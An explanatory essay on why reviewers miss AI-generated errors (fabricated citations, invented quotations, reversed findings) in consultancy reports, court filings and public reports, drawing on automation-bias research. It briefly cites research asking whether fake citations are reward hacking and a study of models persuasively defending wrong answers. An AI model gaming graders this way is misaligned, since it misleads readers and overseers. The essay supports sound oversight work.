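# Why human reviewers miss errors in AI-assisted official reports, court filings and consultancy work

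## What reviewing an AI-assisted draft involves

In human review, a person checks a document before an organisation issues it. Government departments, law firms and consultancies have long depended on this, and they now use it for drafts written partly by language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar tools. These models generate text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. A reviewer here is anyone who must check the draft before it is issued, whether the author, a senior colleague, the client or the publisher.

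False material gets past these reviewers. Much of it consists of fabricated citations, which refer to a work, court case or passage that does not exist. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, cites a database of more than 2,290 incidents in legal work. For scholarship, *MuninAI* (2026) cites an audit that estimated there were about 146,000 hallucinated (plausible but false) citations in the preprints and journal articles of 2025. Consultancy work has the same problem, as the Australian government found in 2025 with a report it had bought from Deloitte.

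### From source material to release

A typical case is a consultancy's report to a government department. The consultants first gather source material, such as legislation, earlier evaluations, statistics, interviews and academic papers. Whoever gathers it should notice a superseded law or an out-of-date table. A team member then gives a language model some of this material, with instructions, and gets back all or part of a draft. Some sentences will rest on the consultants' documents, some perhaps on a web search the model ran, and some only on the model's training, but they look alike on the page.

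The author checks the draft next. They are closest to the sources and may be the only person who knows which paragraphs a model wrote, so this is the natural point to compare each figure, quotation and reference with its source. A senior colleague then reviews the draft, often without the sources to hand, looking for weak method, conclusions that go beyond the evidence, contradictions between chapters and anything that could embarrass the firm. The client's officials know their own programme and can spot a wrong budget figure or a garbled rule. A publisher's staff look more at style, layout and legal risk. At sign-off, a named person approves the document for issue, and the approval is recorded. By release, people are mostly checking links and page numbers. A court filing can go through a much shorter process, with one lawyer as author, reviewer and signatory.

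The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large official report divided the work of review. Outside specialists read early drafts. An advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations then read the consolidated draft, as did senior advisers and representatives of industry and civil society. The chair held ultimate responsibility. The report has more than 1,100 numbered references, and its acknowledgements separately thank one person for help with quality control and formatting of citations. The panel gave technical feedback, which is a different task from opening each source.

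A person can sign off on a draft without examining it. In March 2026, New York's court system adopted a policy containing a model rule that individual judges may adopt. The rule requires anyone who files an AI-assisted document to review it carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated material, and the signature certifies the review. Williams objects that the certificate shows only that a review took place. Whether the review worked depends on failure rates that nobody has measured. The law firm in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* had told its lawyers in writing to verify AI output themselves, but one of them still filed hallucinated material.

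### How a reference comes to be invented

A model sees enough references in training to reproduce their form (surnames, year, title, journal, volume, pages) almost without fail. But no pattern connects a particular author to a particular volume number, so unless the model has retained that fact from its training text, it fills in something likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on errors about facts that follow no pattern. After its first phase of training, a model should give false answers on at least the share of such facts that appeared exactly once in the training text. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This bound is a special case of a broader result that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate when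 used to sort valid statements from false ones. Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most of the tests that developers optimise for give a point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score and never lowers it. Three chatbots asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation each gave a different wrong title.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) examines a reference that GPT-4.1 invented when asked for papers on a marketing technique. Some of the authors' names, the opening of the title and the name of the journal came from different genuine publications. Niimi then had the model produce 100 computer-science references and checked them by hand: 15 were correct, 68 matched a real paper but had details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. Accuracy rose with the number of times a paper had been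 cited, and above roughly 1,200 citations the model reproduced the record nearly word for word. Official reports and court filings often need rarely cited material, such as a department's own evaluation or a ruling from a minor court. Models seem likely to do worse with these sources, though Niimi tested only computer science.

Niimi's model could not search the web, and search makes a large difference to fabrication rates. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without search and found fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. Among the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabrications. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations from biomedical research agents, which are models that carry out searches and other steps by themselves, and found only about 35 invented identifiers, or 0.7%. Search does not rule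 out fabrication, though. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), on agents in the earth sciences, describes a literature-review session in which 7 of 21 cited DOIs (permanent codes for publications) had never appeared in any search result the agent retrieved. So a reviewer cannot tell just by reading a reference list whether nearly all of its entries are real or a third are invented.

### Reading for sense and verification

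Reading a draft for sense means following the argument, noticing contradictions, and judging whether the claims are plausible and the tone is right. Verifying it means comparing its statements with their sources. A reviewer can read a report for sense very well and improve every chapter without opening any of its sources.

Fabricated citations easily survive that kind of reading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that they look as well supported as real ones to anyone who does not check. The paper sets out to test whether training makes this worse, since developers reward models for answers that people or automated graders prefer, and few of those graders look anything up. If it does, training would favour exactly the references that get past a busy reviewer. Unsupported numbers can get past a reviewer in the same way. *From FAIR to AWARE* records an answer that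 placed an inland city "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline", although the data supplied to the model contained no such distance. The figure was roughly right, and its precision would, if anything, reassure a reader.

Reviewers who know the subject also miss errors. Niimi cites an investigation of three leading conferences on language processing, which found hallucinated citations in nearly 300 papers that had passed peer review in 2024 and 2025. Conferences ask reviewers mainly to judge the research. To verify a citation, a reviewer must also find out whether the source exists and then whether it supports the claim.

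### The person left to watch the machine

Psychologists had described this reviewer's position long before language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and flight decks, where engineers had given routine control to machines and kept a person to supervise. Bainbridge argued that the engineers regarded the operator as unreliable, yet left the operator to do the tasks they could not think how to automate and to notice when the machine went wrong. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which little happens. Operators also stop monitoring equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. The classic remedy is to make them keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

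Bainbridge remarks in passing that manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they look at as part of controlling the plant, and this may be the remark of hers that best fits document work. An author who writes a literature review by hand has to open the papers, and so notices when one is missing or has a different conclusion. Drafting with a model removes that reason to open them, so checking them becomes a separate task that somebody has to decide to do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that Simkute and colleagues made the general point in 2024 that generative AI moves knowledge workers from producing content to evaluating it.

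Reviewing a draft is only partly like monitoring a control room. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible partly because a computer makes decisions faster than a person can follow them, but a draft doesn't change while someone reviews it. Williams notes that a lawyer, unlike an airline pilot, can examine the output before relying on it. Checking whether a case exists doesn't take superhuman judgement either. Missing content, such as a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions, is closer to impossible to catch, because nothing on the page points to it and the reviewer can find it only by redoing the research.

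### Complacency, automation bias and the argument over blame

Most of the terms for these failures come from research on automation. Complacency is checking a source less than the risk of error warrants because one assumes it is reliable. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than other available evidence, and so accepting its errors. If a draft cites a court case, a reviewer who does not look it up because the last ten drafts were sound is complacent. One who looks it up, finds nothing and concludes that the database must be incomplete shows automation bias but not complacency.

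Complacency and automation bias are hard to separate in practice, since someone who trusts the machine too much will usually also check it too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and treated them as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central role. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A partner who reviews a report between meetings is in a similar position, although most of the experiments used simulated instruments rather than prose.

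Automation bias can lead a person to accept something wrong that the machine produced (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). Bengio and colleagues report that studies of aviation and task monitoring found both, with automation that involved no AI. A reviewer who accepts an invented case makes an error of commission. Errors of omission require a machine that issues warnings. For example, a reviewer might examine the three references marked by a firm's citation checker and overlook a false quotation attached to a fourth. Williams uses "omission" differently, to mean authorities or facts absent from the draft, which is the missing content described above.

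Some researchers doubt that "complacency" explains anything. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) called it a folk model: it substitutes one label for another without identifying anything measurable, it is hard to falsify, and people apply it to situations it was never meant for. In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) repeats an older complaint that the explanation is circular, because the evidence that an operator was complacent is the same loss of awareness that complacency is supposed to explain. He worries more about how such terms are used outside the laboratory, and describes a criminal trial in which the prosecution treated an operator's "lost situation awareness" as negligence. Similarly, a firm that attributes a fabricated citation to a complacent reviewer has restated that the reviewer missed the error, and has avoided asking about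 the deadline or whether the reviewer had the sources.

The critics seem right about how people use the word "complacency" after something has gone wrong. Their argument is weaker against complacency as a measure of behaviour, because an observer can count how many of the references a reviewer opened without knowing whether any were false. It is still difficult to say how many the reviewer should have opened, particularly when fabrication rates range from under 1% to over 90% depending on the model and its tools.

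A fabricated citation can reach print because reviewers checked it and missed the error, or because nobody checked it. Checking here means trying to compare the reference with its source; rereading the line doesn't count. If reviewers did check, the fault lies in attention or judgement, and better tools or training might help. If nobody checked, urging reviewers to concentrate will do little, because the task may not have been assigned to anyone or given any time. The published document and its signature are the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as a marked-up draft, a log of the sources someone opened, or a reviewer's candid account of what they did.

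## The errors these drafts contain and the check that would reveal each

A check that reveals one kind of error can miss another. A reviewer who searches for every title in a reference list will find the invented papers, but won't notice that the draft has reversed the finding of a real one. It helps to sort the errors by what a reviewer must do to find them.

Many of the best-documented examples come from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking citations. It has investigated reports by KPMG, PwC and Accenture, and it has a commercial interest in finding fault with them. Its KPMG investigation, *Chasing the Hallucinations*, ends by inviting readers to try its citation checker. GPTZero acknowledges in the investigation that the checker flags any reference it can't verify online, so it raises false alarms about genuine sources. But GPTZero also published its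 verdict on each of KPMG's 45 citations, so anyone can repeat the checks. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* reports that the Financial Times verified the errors.

GPTZero calls a reference "hallucinated" if its source doesn't exist, but also if the source is real and the title is garbled. A reviewer needs to distinguish the two, because a claim with an invented source may have to be removed, while a claim with a real source may only need its reference corrected.

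### Fabricated citations

In a report on protecting electric-vehicle chargers from cyberattack, PwC Middle East cited a 2024 paper about electric vehicles and air quality in Riyadh. The reference looks complete, with three authors, a journal, a volume and issue, page numbers and a DOI. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* on PwC, a later article in the same series, reports finding no trace of the paper and no match in that volume of the journal. International Accounting Bulletin adds that no such study was credited to the supposed authors.

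The quickest way to check whether a reference is real is to follow its DOI, and searching for the exact title takes little longer. If both fail, the reviewer can look at the contents page of the journal volume. Details such as a DOI or volume number make a fabricated reference more convincing, but a reviewer can check each of them.

A reviewer may recognise the author named in a citation even though the paper doesn't exist. Fortune's *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research* (2025) describes a report for a Canadian government that credited fabricated papers to real researchers, who denied having written them. Emailing those researchers would have revealed the error.

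A failed search is weaker evidence of fabrication when the source is obscure, as it often is in official reports. According to Raconteur, GPTZero found that 16 of the 27 citations in a 2025 EY Canada report were to nonexistent sources and that another four "may not exist online". A department's internal evaluation, for example, can be genuine but not appear online. The reviewer can then ask the drafter for a copy, since anyone who used the document should be able to produce it.

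### How often models invent references

Models that can search the web invent far fewer references, but newer models without search show no clear improvement over older ones. The 2026 models in the biomedical test fabricated references about twice as often as GPT-4.1 did in Niimi's test. The two tests used different subjects and prompts, so the comparison doesn't establish that newer models are worse.

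Hallucinated citations have meanwhile become more common in published work. Raconteur cites a study in The Lancet which found that their frequency in biomedical papers rose 12-fold between 2023 and early 2026, by which time about one paper in 176 contained fabricated references. Another study that Raconteur cites found that 2% of all citations in papers on the Social Science Research Network, a repository for working papers, were hallucinated. That is a far higher rate than the biomedical one, which counts papers, because a single paper can have dozens of citations. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero found hallucinated citations in at least 53 of more than 4,000 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. All of them had passed peer review. GPTZero thought that about half of the affected papers were likely to be AI-generated or involved heavy AI use.

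These counts from published work depend partly on how many authors use a model, whether it can search, and how many people check the result, so they don't measure how reliable the models are. The number of published fabrications could keep rising even if each new model invents fewer references, because more people write with models.

If most drafting tools start searching the web, wholly invented works should make up a smaller share of citation errors. Four PwC reports may be an early sign of this. GPTZero classed only four citations across them as hallucinated, but identified thirteen claims that the cited source did not support.

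### Real sources with altered details

KPMG's October 2025 customer service report, *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, includes case studies of companies that supposedly use AI agents. GPTZero judged that only five of its 45 citations were accurate. Another 28 had a real source but a paraphrased title or other false details, and the remaining 12 were too vague to trace.

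One of KPMG's entries, for example, named the bank BNP Paribas as the author of "AI Integration: Transforming Financial Journeys". The closest match is an article on The Banking Scene titled "BNP Paribas Accelerates AI Integration: What This Means in Practice". KPMG had the right site and subject but listed the subject as the author. Searching for KPMG's title in quotation marks would not find the article.

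That search also catches this kind of error. When a reviewer finds a near match instead of an exact one, they can open the page and copy the title from it. The vague entries are harder to check, such as one that gives only the name of a Czech online shop, the words "AI-enhanced Retail Logistics" and the year. The reviewer can ask the drafter for the link and cut the claim if there isn't one.

Altered details in a citation are poor evidence of whether a person or an AI made the mistake. Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) quotes Toby Murray, who has seen conference reviewers flag minor slips as possible hallucinations and points out that ordinary citation generators such as Google Scholar also make errors. In its case against KPMG, GPTZero points to the consistency of the errors, arguing that a person might misremember a title or two but would hardly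 paraphrase 40 out of 45. GPTZero also found nine consecutive entries in a different format, with titles in quotation marks, and these include four of the five accurate citations. It suspects that a better tool produced the nine entries or that a person edited them. That seems reasonable, and a reviewer who sees the format change partway down a reference list could usefully ask why. Still, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), a public record of the KPMG case, describes the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. KPMG has since taken the report down, according to Going Concern, an accounting news site.

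There was a plainer clue in PwC's cybersecurity report, where one web address ended with a tag that ChatGPT adds to the links it supplies. A reviewer can use the tag to decide which references to open first, though it shows only where somebody got the link, not that the source is wrong.

### Invented quotations

Deloitte's report for the Australian government contained fabricated quotations attributed to a federal court judge and references to nonexistent reports. Deloitte removed them from a corrected version dated September 26, 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Lawyers have also put false quotations into court filings.

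An invented quotation can pass a citation check because the judge and the case may both be real. To catch it, the reviewer has to open the judgment and search for five or six consecutive words of the quotation. This takes very little time and also catches a milder error, a paraphrase that the drafter or the model has put in quotation marks.

Deloitte wrote that its updates "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations" of the report. If that is true, and it may well be, then no finding depended on the words attributed to a judge that Deloitte deleted. A reviewer could have asked before publication what purpose those words served.

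### Misattributed citations

A misattributed citation refers to a real source that does not support the claim. Finding one takes more work because the reviewer has to open the source and read some of it. GPTZero did this for the 33 KPMG citations it could trace, and the totals for its labels are as follows.

| Condition of the reference | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
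|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Real source, altered details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, while 11 of the 28 garbled ones did. Five is a small sample, and some of the labels are debatable. GPTZero marked one source down to partial support because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor source, but that is an objection to the source's quality rather than to its support for the claim. One of the accurate references may have failed only because KPMG put the footnote two paragraphs too late. Even so, a reviewer who only confirmed that the sources existed would have learned little about whether KPMG's claims were true.

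A reviewer can often catch an error by searching the source for the one word or number on which the claim depends. KPMG cited a 2019 press release to show that the Japanese railway company JR East uses AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruption. The press release doesn't mention AI, and its date alone should have raised doubt, since companies could not buy such agents until about five years later. KPMG's source for its claim about the Dutch telecoms company KPN does contain the word "agents", but it refers to human agents, so the reviewer also has to read the sentence around the word.

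The same method works on figures. PwC Middle East put the number of public charging points for electric vehicles in China at 13 million, citing the International Energy Agency's outlook for 2025. The agency's figure was 3.58 million. GPTZero suspects the number was confused with electric-car sales, which were 13 million in a later edition of the agency's data. Searching the cited outlook for "13 million" would have been enough to cast doubt on the number.

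A reviewer can often see that a reference doesn't support a specific claim without reading much of it. PwC claimed that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using a PwC framework called Citizen Pulse to improve their services. For Denmark and Australia, it cited the front pages of the governments' service portals, which don't mention the framework. GPTZero concluded that PwC appeared to have hallucinated a product and four government customers. But GPTZero also found that PwC Australia had run surveys under the Citizen Pulse name between 2018 and 2023, so the product may not be entirely invented. PwC could have checked the claim by asking its own staff.

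A reviewer can easily check any case study by asking the organisation it describes. The Decoder reports that UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what KPMG had written about their use of AI. KPMG could have sent each of them the relevant paragraph before publication.

The Accenture case became public in November 2026. GPTZero flagged 15 of the 89 citations in a paper on AI in African agriculture by Accenture's African arm and IE University in Spain. According to one passage, predictive AI had raised the accuracy of detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1%. GPTZero reported that the cited study was about cocoa growing in Africa. A reviewer could probably have caught the wrong continent by reading only the abstract.

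GPTZero flagged 16 more citations in two papers that Accenture researchers had posted online but that were not official company publications, bringing the total to 31. Tech Times UK called the citations "fake" in its headline, but its reporter cautions in the article against treating them as 31 nonexistent studies, because GPTZero also counts real publications cited with a wrong title, date or author.

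Accenture told the Financial Times that its review of the agriculture paper had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations. It promised to correct and republish the paper but declined to explain how it had reached its conclusion. IE University said its authors were reviewing the sources and would correct any confirmed errors. According to Sina's *埃森哲被指发布充斥AI幻觉论文，曾裁员不会用AI员工* (2026), a Chinese account of the newspaper's coverage, GPTZero's co-founder said the great majority of the errors fit the pattern of AI hallucination rather than the occasional slips of human research. Nobody outside Accenture can determine the cause from the published paper, but a reviewer who opened the cocoa study would have seen the error without needing to know its cause.

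PwC Middle East did not dispute the faults in the same way. It told the Financial Times that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations". In a statement carried by eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*, it also said that it expects all its people to follow its quality control processes. It did not explain how the errors had got past them.

### Reversed findings

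A draft can have the right source, subject and dates and still reverse the finding. This happened at the University of Hawaiʻi in the summer of 2026. On June 29 the economist Michael Roberts published a report on the state's electricity, written with the doctoral student Ethan Hartley, through the university's Economic Research Organization (UHERO). They argued that the island of Oʻahu did not need a new power plant that burned gas or any other fuel, because large solar farms would be cheaper.

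No one has attributed the first error to AI. The local utility, Hawaiian Electric, pointed out that the report used old solar prices. According to Civil Beat (2026), a Hawaiian news site, Roberts had put the price at 8 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, which was right for 2018, but it had since risen to between 21 and 23 cents. Roberts made a worse mistake when correcting this. The revised report described mainland contract prices for solar power with storage as "flat to falling" between 2018 and 2024, when they had doubled. In Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *UHERO fellow admits error in energy report came from AI* (2026), Roberts explains that the statement came from an AI assistant, which had wrongly summarised a study by Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory.

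"I leaned on the AI assistant and did not check what it wrote," Roberts told the station, adding that it had looked right. "Flat to falling" looked plausible because an energy economist might write it and it fit the report's argument that solar power was cheap. Roberts later acknowledged that some of the report's errors had made the case against the gas plant look stronger than the corrected data did. One clue in the surrounding material was that solar prices in Hawaiʻi had roughly doubled since 2018. A careful reader might have wondered why mainland prices had not moved, but could also have put the difference down to island costs.

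To catch a reversed finding, a reviewer has to check the direction of the result in the source. They can limit the work by marking only the words that give a direction, such as "rose", "fell", "more" and "fewer", and looking up the marked sentences that matter to the argument. Checking that the Berkeley Lab study existed and was about solar prices would not have revealed the reversal.

Roberts introduced the false statement after publication, in a correction responding to a critic that, by his own account, he wrote too quickly. An organisation that reviews a report thoroughly before release can still let a hurried paragraph through afterwards. UHERO's checks were less thorough than that, since reports by its fellows do not always go through peer review. Its director, Carl Bonham, told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that people tend to rely on a faculty member's integrity and care, and "for much of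 what we do, that's not enough".

The university announced on July 7 that the report's author was temporarily withdrawing it to correct the errors and review it fully. The university's statement, University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Faculty author temporarily withdraws UHERO report on Hawaiʻi's electricity future* (2026), attributes the findings to the authors and not to UHERO, and adds that UHERO is reviewing its publication standards. It does not mention AI, so its readers would have learned that the report had errors but not where the worst of them came from. Their source is public only because Roberts told reporters. Roberts expects the main conclusion, that solar power is the cheapest option, to survive the corrections.

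### Templated and duplicated text

Each error described so far is in a single sentence or reference, and a reviewer can find it by comparing that item with its source. This check may not reveal repeated wording, because each copy may be accurate and read well by itself.

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, gives each school a report card with a section on next steps. Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *Alarm over ‘generic’ wording in 12 Ofsted report cards*, reports that the same 71-word paragraph appeared in 12 of the 103 cards then published. It urged leaders to keep up their work in all areas and overcome barriers in order to have a "transformational impact for all pupils". The 12 schools included primaries, secondaries, two technical colleges and two special schools. Adrian Gray, a former inspector, first noticed the wording in the cards of a special school and a secondary academy, two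 schools that seemed unlikely to need identical advice.

Ofsted denied that AI had written the cards. It said all 12 schools had received "strong standard" or better in every area, so their next steps drew on the criteria for the grade above, "exceptional". It admitted that the wording was generic and said it was working on language better suited to each school. The explanation is plausible, because inspectors who copy from the same criteria will produce the same sentences without any software. Repetition is a good reason to ask whether anyone fitted the text to the case, but it can't show that a model wrote it.

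Suspicion of AI was understandable, because Ofsted has been developing an AI writing tool, though for a different kind of inspection. Ofsted's *AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)*, a public transparency record from November 2025, describes a tool for reports on children's homes. The inspector uploads written evidence and enters a judgement, and a version of GPT-4.1 then suggests wording for three sections of the report. The inspector edits this text before the usual quality assurance. At that time the tool was still in development, with a few test users, and Ofsted expected it to run several hundred times a week if it went live.

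Ofsted lists more consistent first drafts as an expected benefit of the tool, and for house style they probably are. But as reports become more alike, reviewers will find it harder to tell consistent style from advice that nobody has adapted to the particular home. Ofsted seems to recognise part of this difficulty, since it notes that quality assurance will require more comparison with the inspection evidence than might have happened before.

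A reviewer reading one report card at a time could not have found the shared paragraph, however careful they were, because they had nothing to compare it with. To find repeated text, a reviewer can search for a distinctive sentence across the published set or use software that detects repetition. When only one report is available, they can ask whether a paragraph would still be true with another school's name in it.

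Repetition inside a single document is easier to find. GPTZero found the same subtitle and paragraph on pages 4 and 10 of PwC's Citizen Pulse report, which it classed as a human error, probably a copy-and-paste slip. Elsewhere PwC stated three times in two pages that human error causes 90% of traffic accidents, citing a different source each time. Paul Esau, a researcher at GPTZero, accepted that the claim was genuine but argued that no human would cite it like that. However, a tired team merging three people's drafts might. Searching the draft for "90%" would have found all three versions, and the editor could then have kept the best source and cut the other two.

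### Missing content

Some gaps in a document show up in the numbering. PwC's cybersecurity report, for instance, had no reference 5 and no footnote for reference 4, which anyone counting down the list would have seen. The Citizen Pulse report had a more serious gap. PwC called the framework a "dynamic mechanism" and an "innovative approach" but, according to GPTZero, never defined it. Reviewers can find a gap like this by trying to explain the main idea in one sentence, using only the information in the draft.

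Missing analysis is harder to see. The Hawaiʻi State Energy Office's *Review of the Hartley/Roberts Report on Hawaiʻi's Electricity Future* advised against basing major planning decisions on the report, partly because it found the analysis of reliability and land use inadequate to support the conclusions. The office did not blame AI for this, and it was not a neutral reader, since the state's governor was promoting the gas plant. But an opponent with technical knowledge is well placed to notice what an author has left out, and Roberts has since invited the report's critics to send in their objections.

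Before opening the draft, a reviewer without such an opponent can list what it should cover, starting with the client's instructions. For a power-system report, the list would include maintaining the electricity supply when the sun isn't shining. Someone who reads the draft first will tend to accept its chapter headings as the full set of topics. A list won't reveal a contrary study that the reviewer has never heard of. Finding one requires a new literature search that doesn't start from the draft's references.

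## Why a single reviewer misses errors

Most of the errors described so far would have taken a reviewer a few minutes to find. Psychologists have several explanations for why competent people miss them. The oldest evidence comes from experiments in simulated cockpits, and the newest from experiments with text written by language models. Many of these experiments measure a catch rate, the share of the errors present that a person finds.

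### Relying on a steady machine

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those with the variable one.

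Some of the steady routines performed poorly throughout, so people may stop watching a machine as much because it is consistent as because it is good. A language model's drafts are also consistent, in that its invented references look just like its real ones.

When Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants nothing to do except monitor, the participants caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. This is a good reason to read a draft without other work at hand, but undivided attention may not be enough. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias even among people with a single task. An attentive person could also see a simulator malfunction on the screen, whereas a false quotation looks like a true one until somebody opens the judgment it supposedly comes from.

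### Following wrong advice

People also follow a machine's wrong instructions when correct information is in front of them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a well-known demonstration of this in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge entered a red zone.

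Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions on what to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

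The students followed wrong instructions even though they knew the aid made mistakes. They overestimated how often it did, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Warning reviewers that a model makes mistakes may therefore achieve little. The students' sense of responsibility seems to have mattered more. The more strongly they agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility, the more wrong instructions they followed, with a correlation of 0.66. However, they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been rationalising their behaviour. In a later experiment, adding a second crew member did not help.

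Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. A firm that judged a drafting tool by the average quality of its reports could likewise see an improvement and overlook a kind of error that its staff would rarely have made on their own.

The experiment recorded button presses, so it can't distinguish students who read the gauge and disbelieved it from those who never looked. Studies of people reviewing text have the same weakness unless they record what people open.

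### Doctors and planted errors

Experiments with planted errors come closer to document review. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes one that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. In a simulation, 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained a significant error. One had a typo in a medicine's name, one gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccines, one failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug.

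At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and about a quarter to a third caught it. Five doctors caught the diabetic emergency, and only one corrected all four errors. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited.

It follows that at least a fifth of the doctors edited a faulty message and left the error in it, even though they had read the draft closely enough to want to improve it. Edits to a document are therefore poor evidence that anyone has verified it.

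In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Medical Economics gives no figures for doctors who wrote replies without a draft, so the AI may not have caused all the errors. A doctor who hadn't kept up with the vaccine guidance might have given the old advice anyway. This explanation is less convincing for the diabetic emergency, because the child had textbook symptoms.

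*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in a planted-error study by Biro's group caught missing content about as often as objective errors. But *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, found that missing content may be particularly difficult to identify. The findings may differ because Biro's doctors could compare the reply with the patient's question, and a list of symptoms suggests what an answer has to mention. Someone reviewing a long report has, at best, the client's instructions to compare it with.

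### What happens when errors become rare

People searching for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects on a screen, a simplified version of airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

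If reviewers of text behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. The search-equipped agents in *OpenBioRQ* invented about one identifier in every 140 citations. At that rate, someone checking reports with 30 references each would get through more than four reports on average before finding an invented identifier. By then they might well have decided the checks were a waste of time.

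Nobody appears to have tested this with text. A test would plant the same errors in several sets of documents, some with many other errors and some with few, and compare the catch rates. Each existing experiment used only one error rate. Biro and colleagues suspected that the many sound drafts had made the doctors less vigilant, but they couldn't confirm it with a single set of 18 drafts.

O'Kane and colleagues report that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a far better result than Biro's doctors achieved. This is some indirect evidence that people review well when errors are common, but the difference in catch rates may have little to do with prevalence. Speech recognition can produce mistakes that are absurd to anyone in the field. One system turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a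 day into at least ten minutes. A language model is more likely to produce an error that makes sense.

Better models may also write more convincing errors. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which a model argued for an answer and a judge decided whether to accept it. The experimenters assigned the model the wrong answer half of the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, and so became less accurate. The drop in accuracy can't be due to errors becoming rarer, because the share of wrong answers never changed. However, the experimenters told the models to defend wrong answers, and a drafting tool that makes a mistake without being told to may be less persuasive.

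The number of published errors can fall even when reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. In the study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed a larger share of the tools when tools were rarer, but they missed fewer in total. The figures work out at 35 missed tools per 1,000 images when half of the images contained one, 16 when a tenth did, and three when a hundredth did. Better models should similarly reduce the number of published errors, unless institutions respond by reviewing much less or publishing much more. The errors that remain will probably be harder to catch.

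### Fluent prose as a sign of care

Polished writing used to be some evidence of effort, because people who took care over their sentences had often taken care over their facts. A model can write polished prose whether or not the facts are right, but readers still seem to be influenced by the polish.

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, ran a randomised trial in which people with relevant expertise edited research abstracts for a hypothetical conference, some written by humans and others by a language model. The payments encouraged participants to bring each abstract up to an acceptable standard. When the experimenters didn't reveal the source, participants made fewer edits to the AI abstracts, often because they found them more readable. Participants with a PhD edited the AI text more extensively than others, so expertise may offer some protection.

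These edits show how much people rewrote, but a reviewer can check every fact in a paragraph without changing a word. Still, a rough sentence makes an editor stop to work out what it means, and the editor has one less reason to stop when the prose already reads well.

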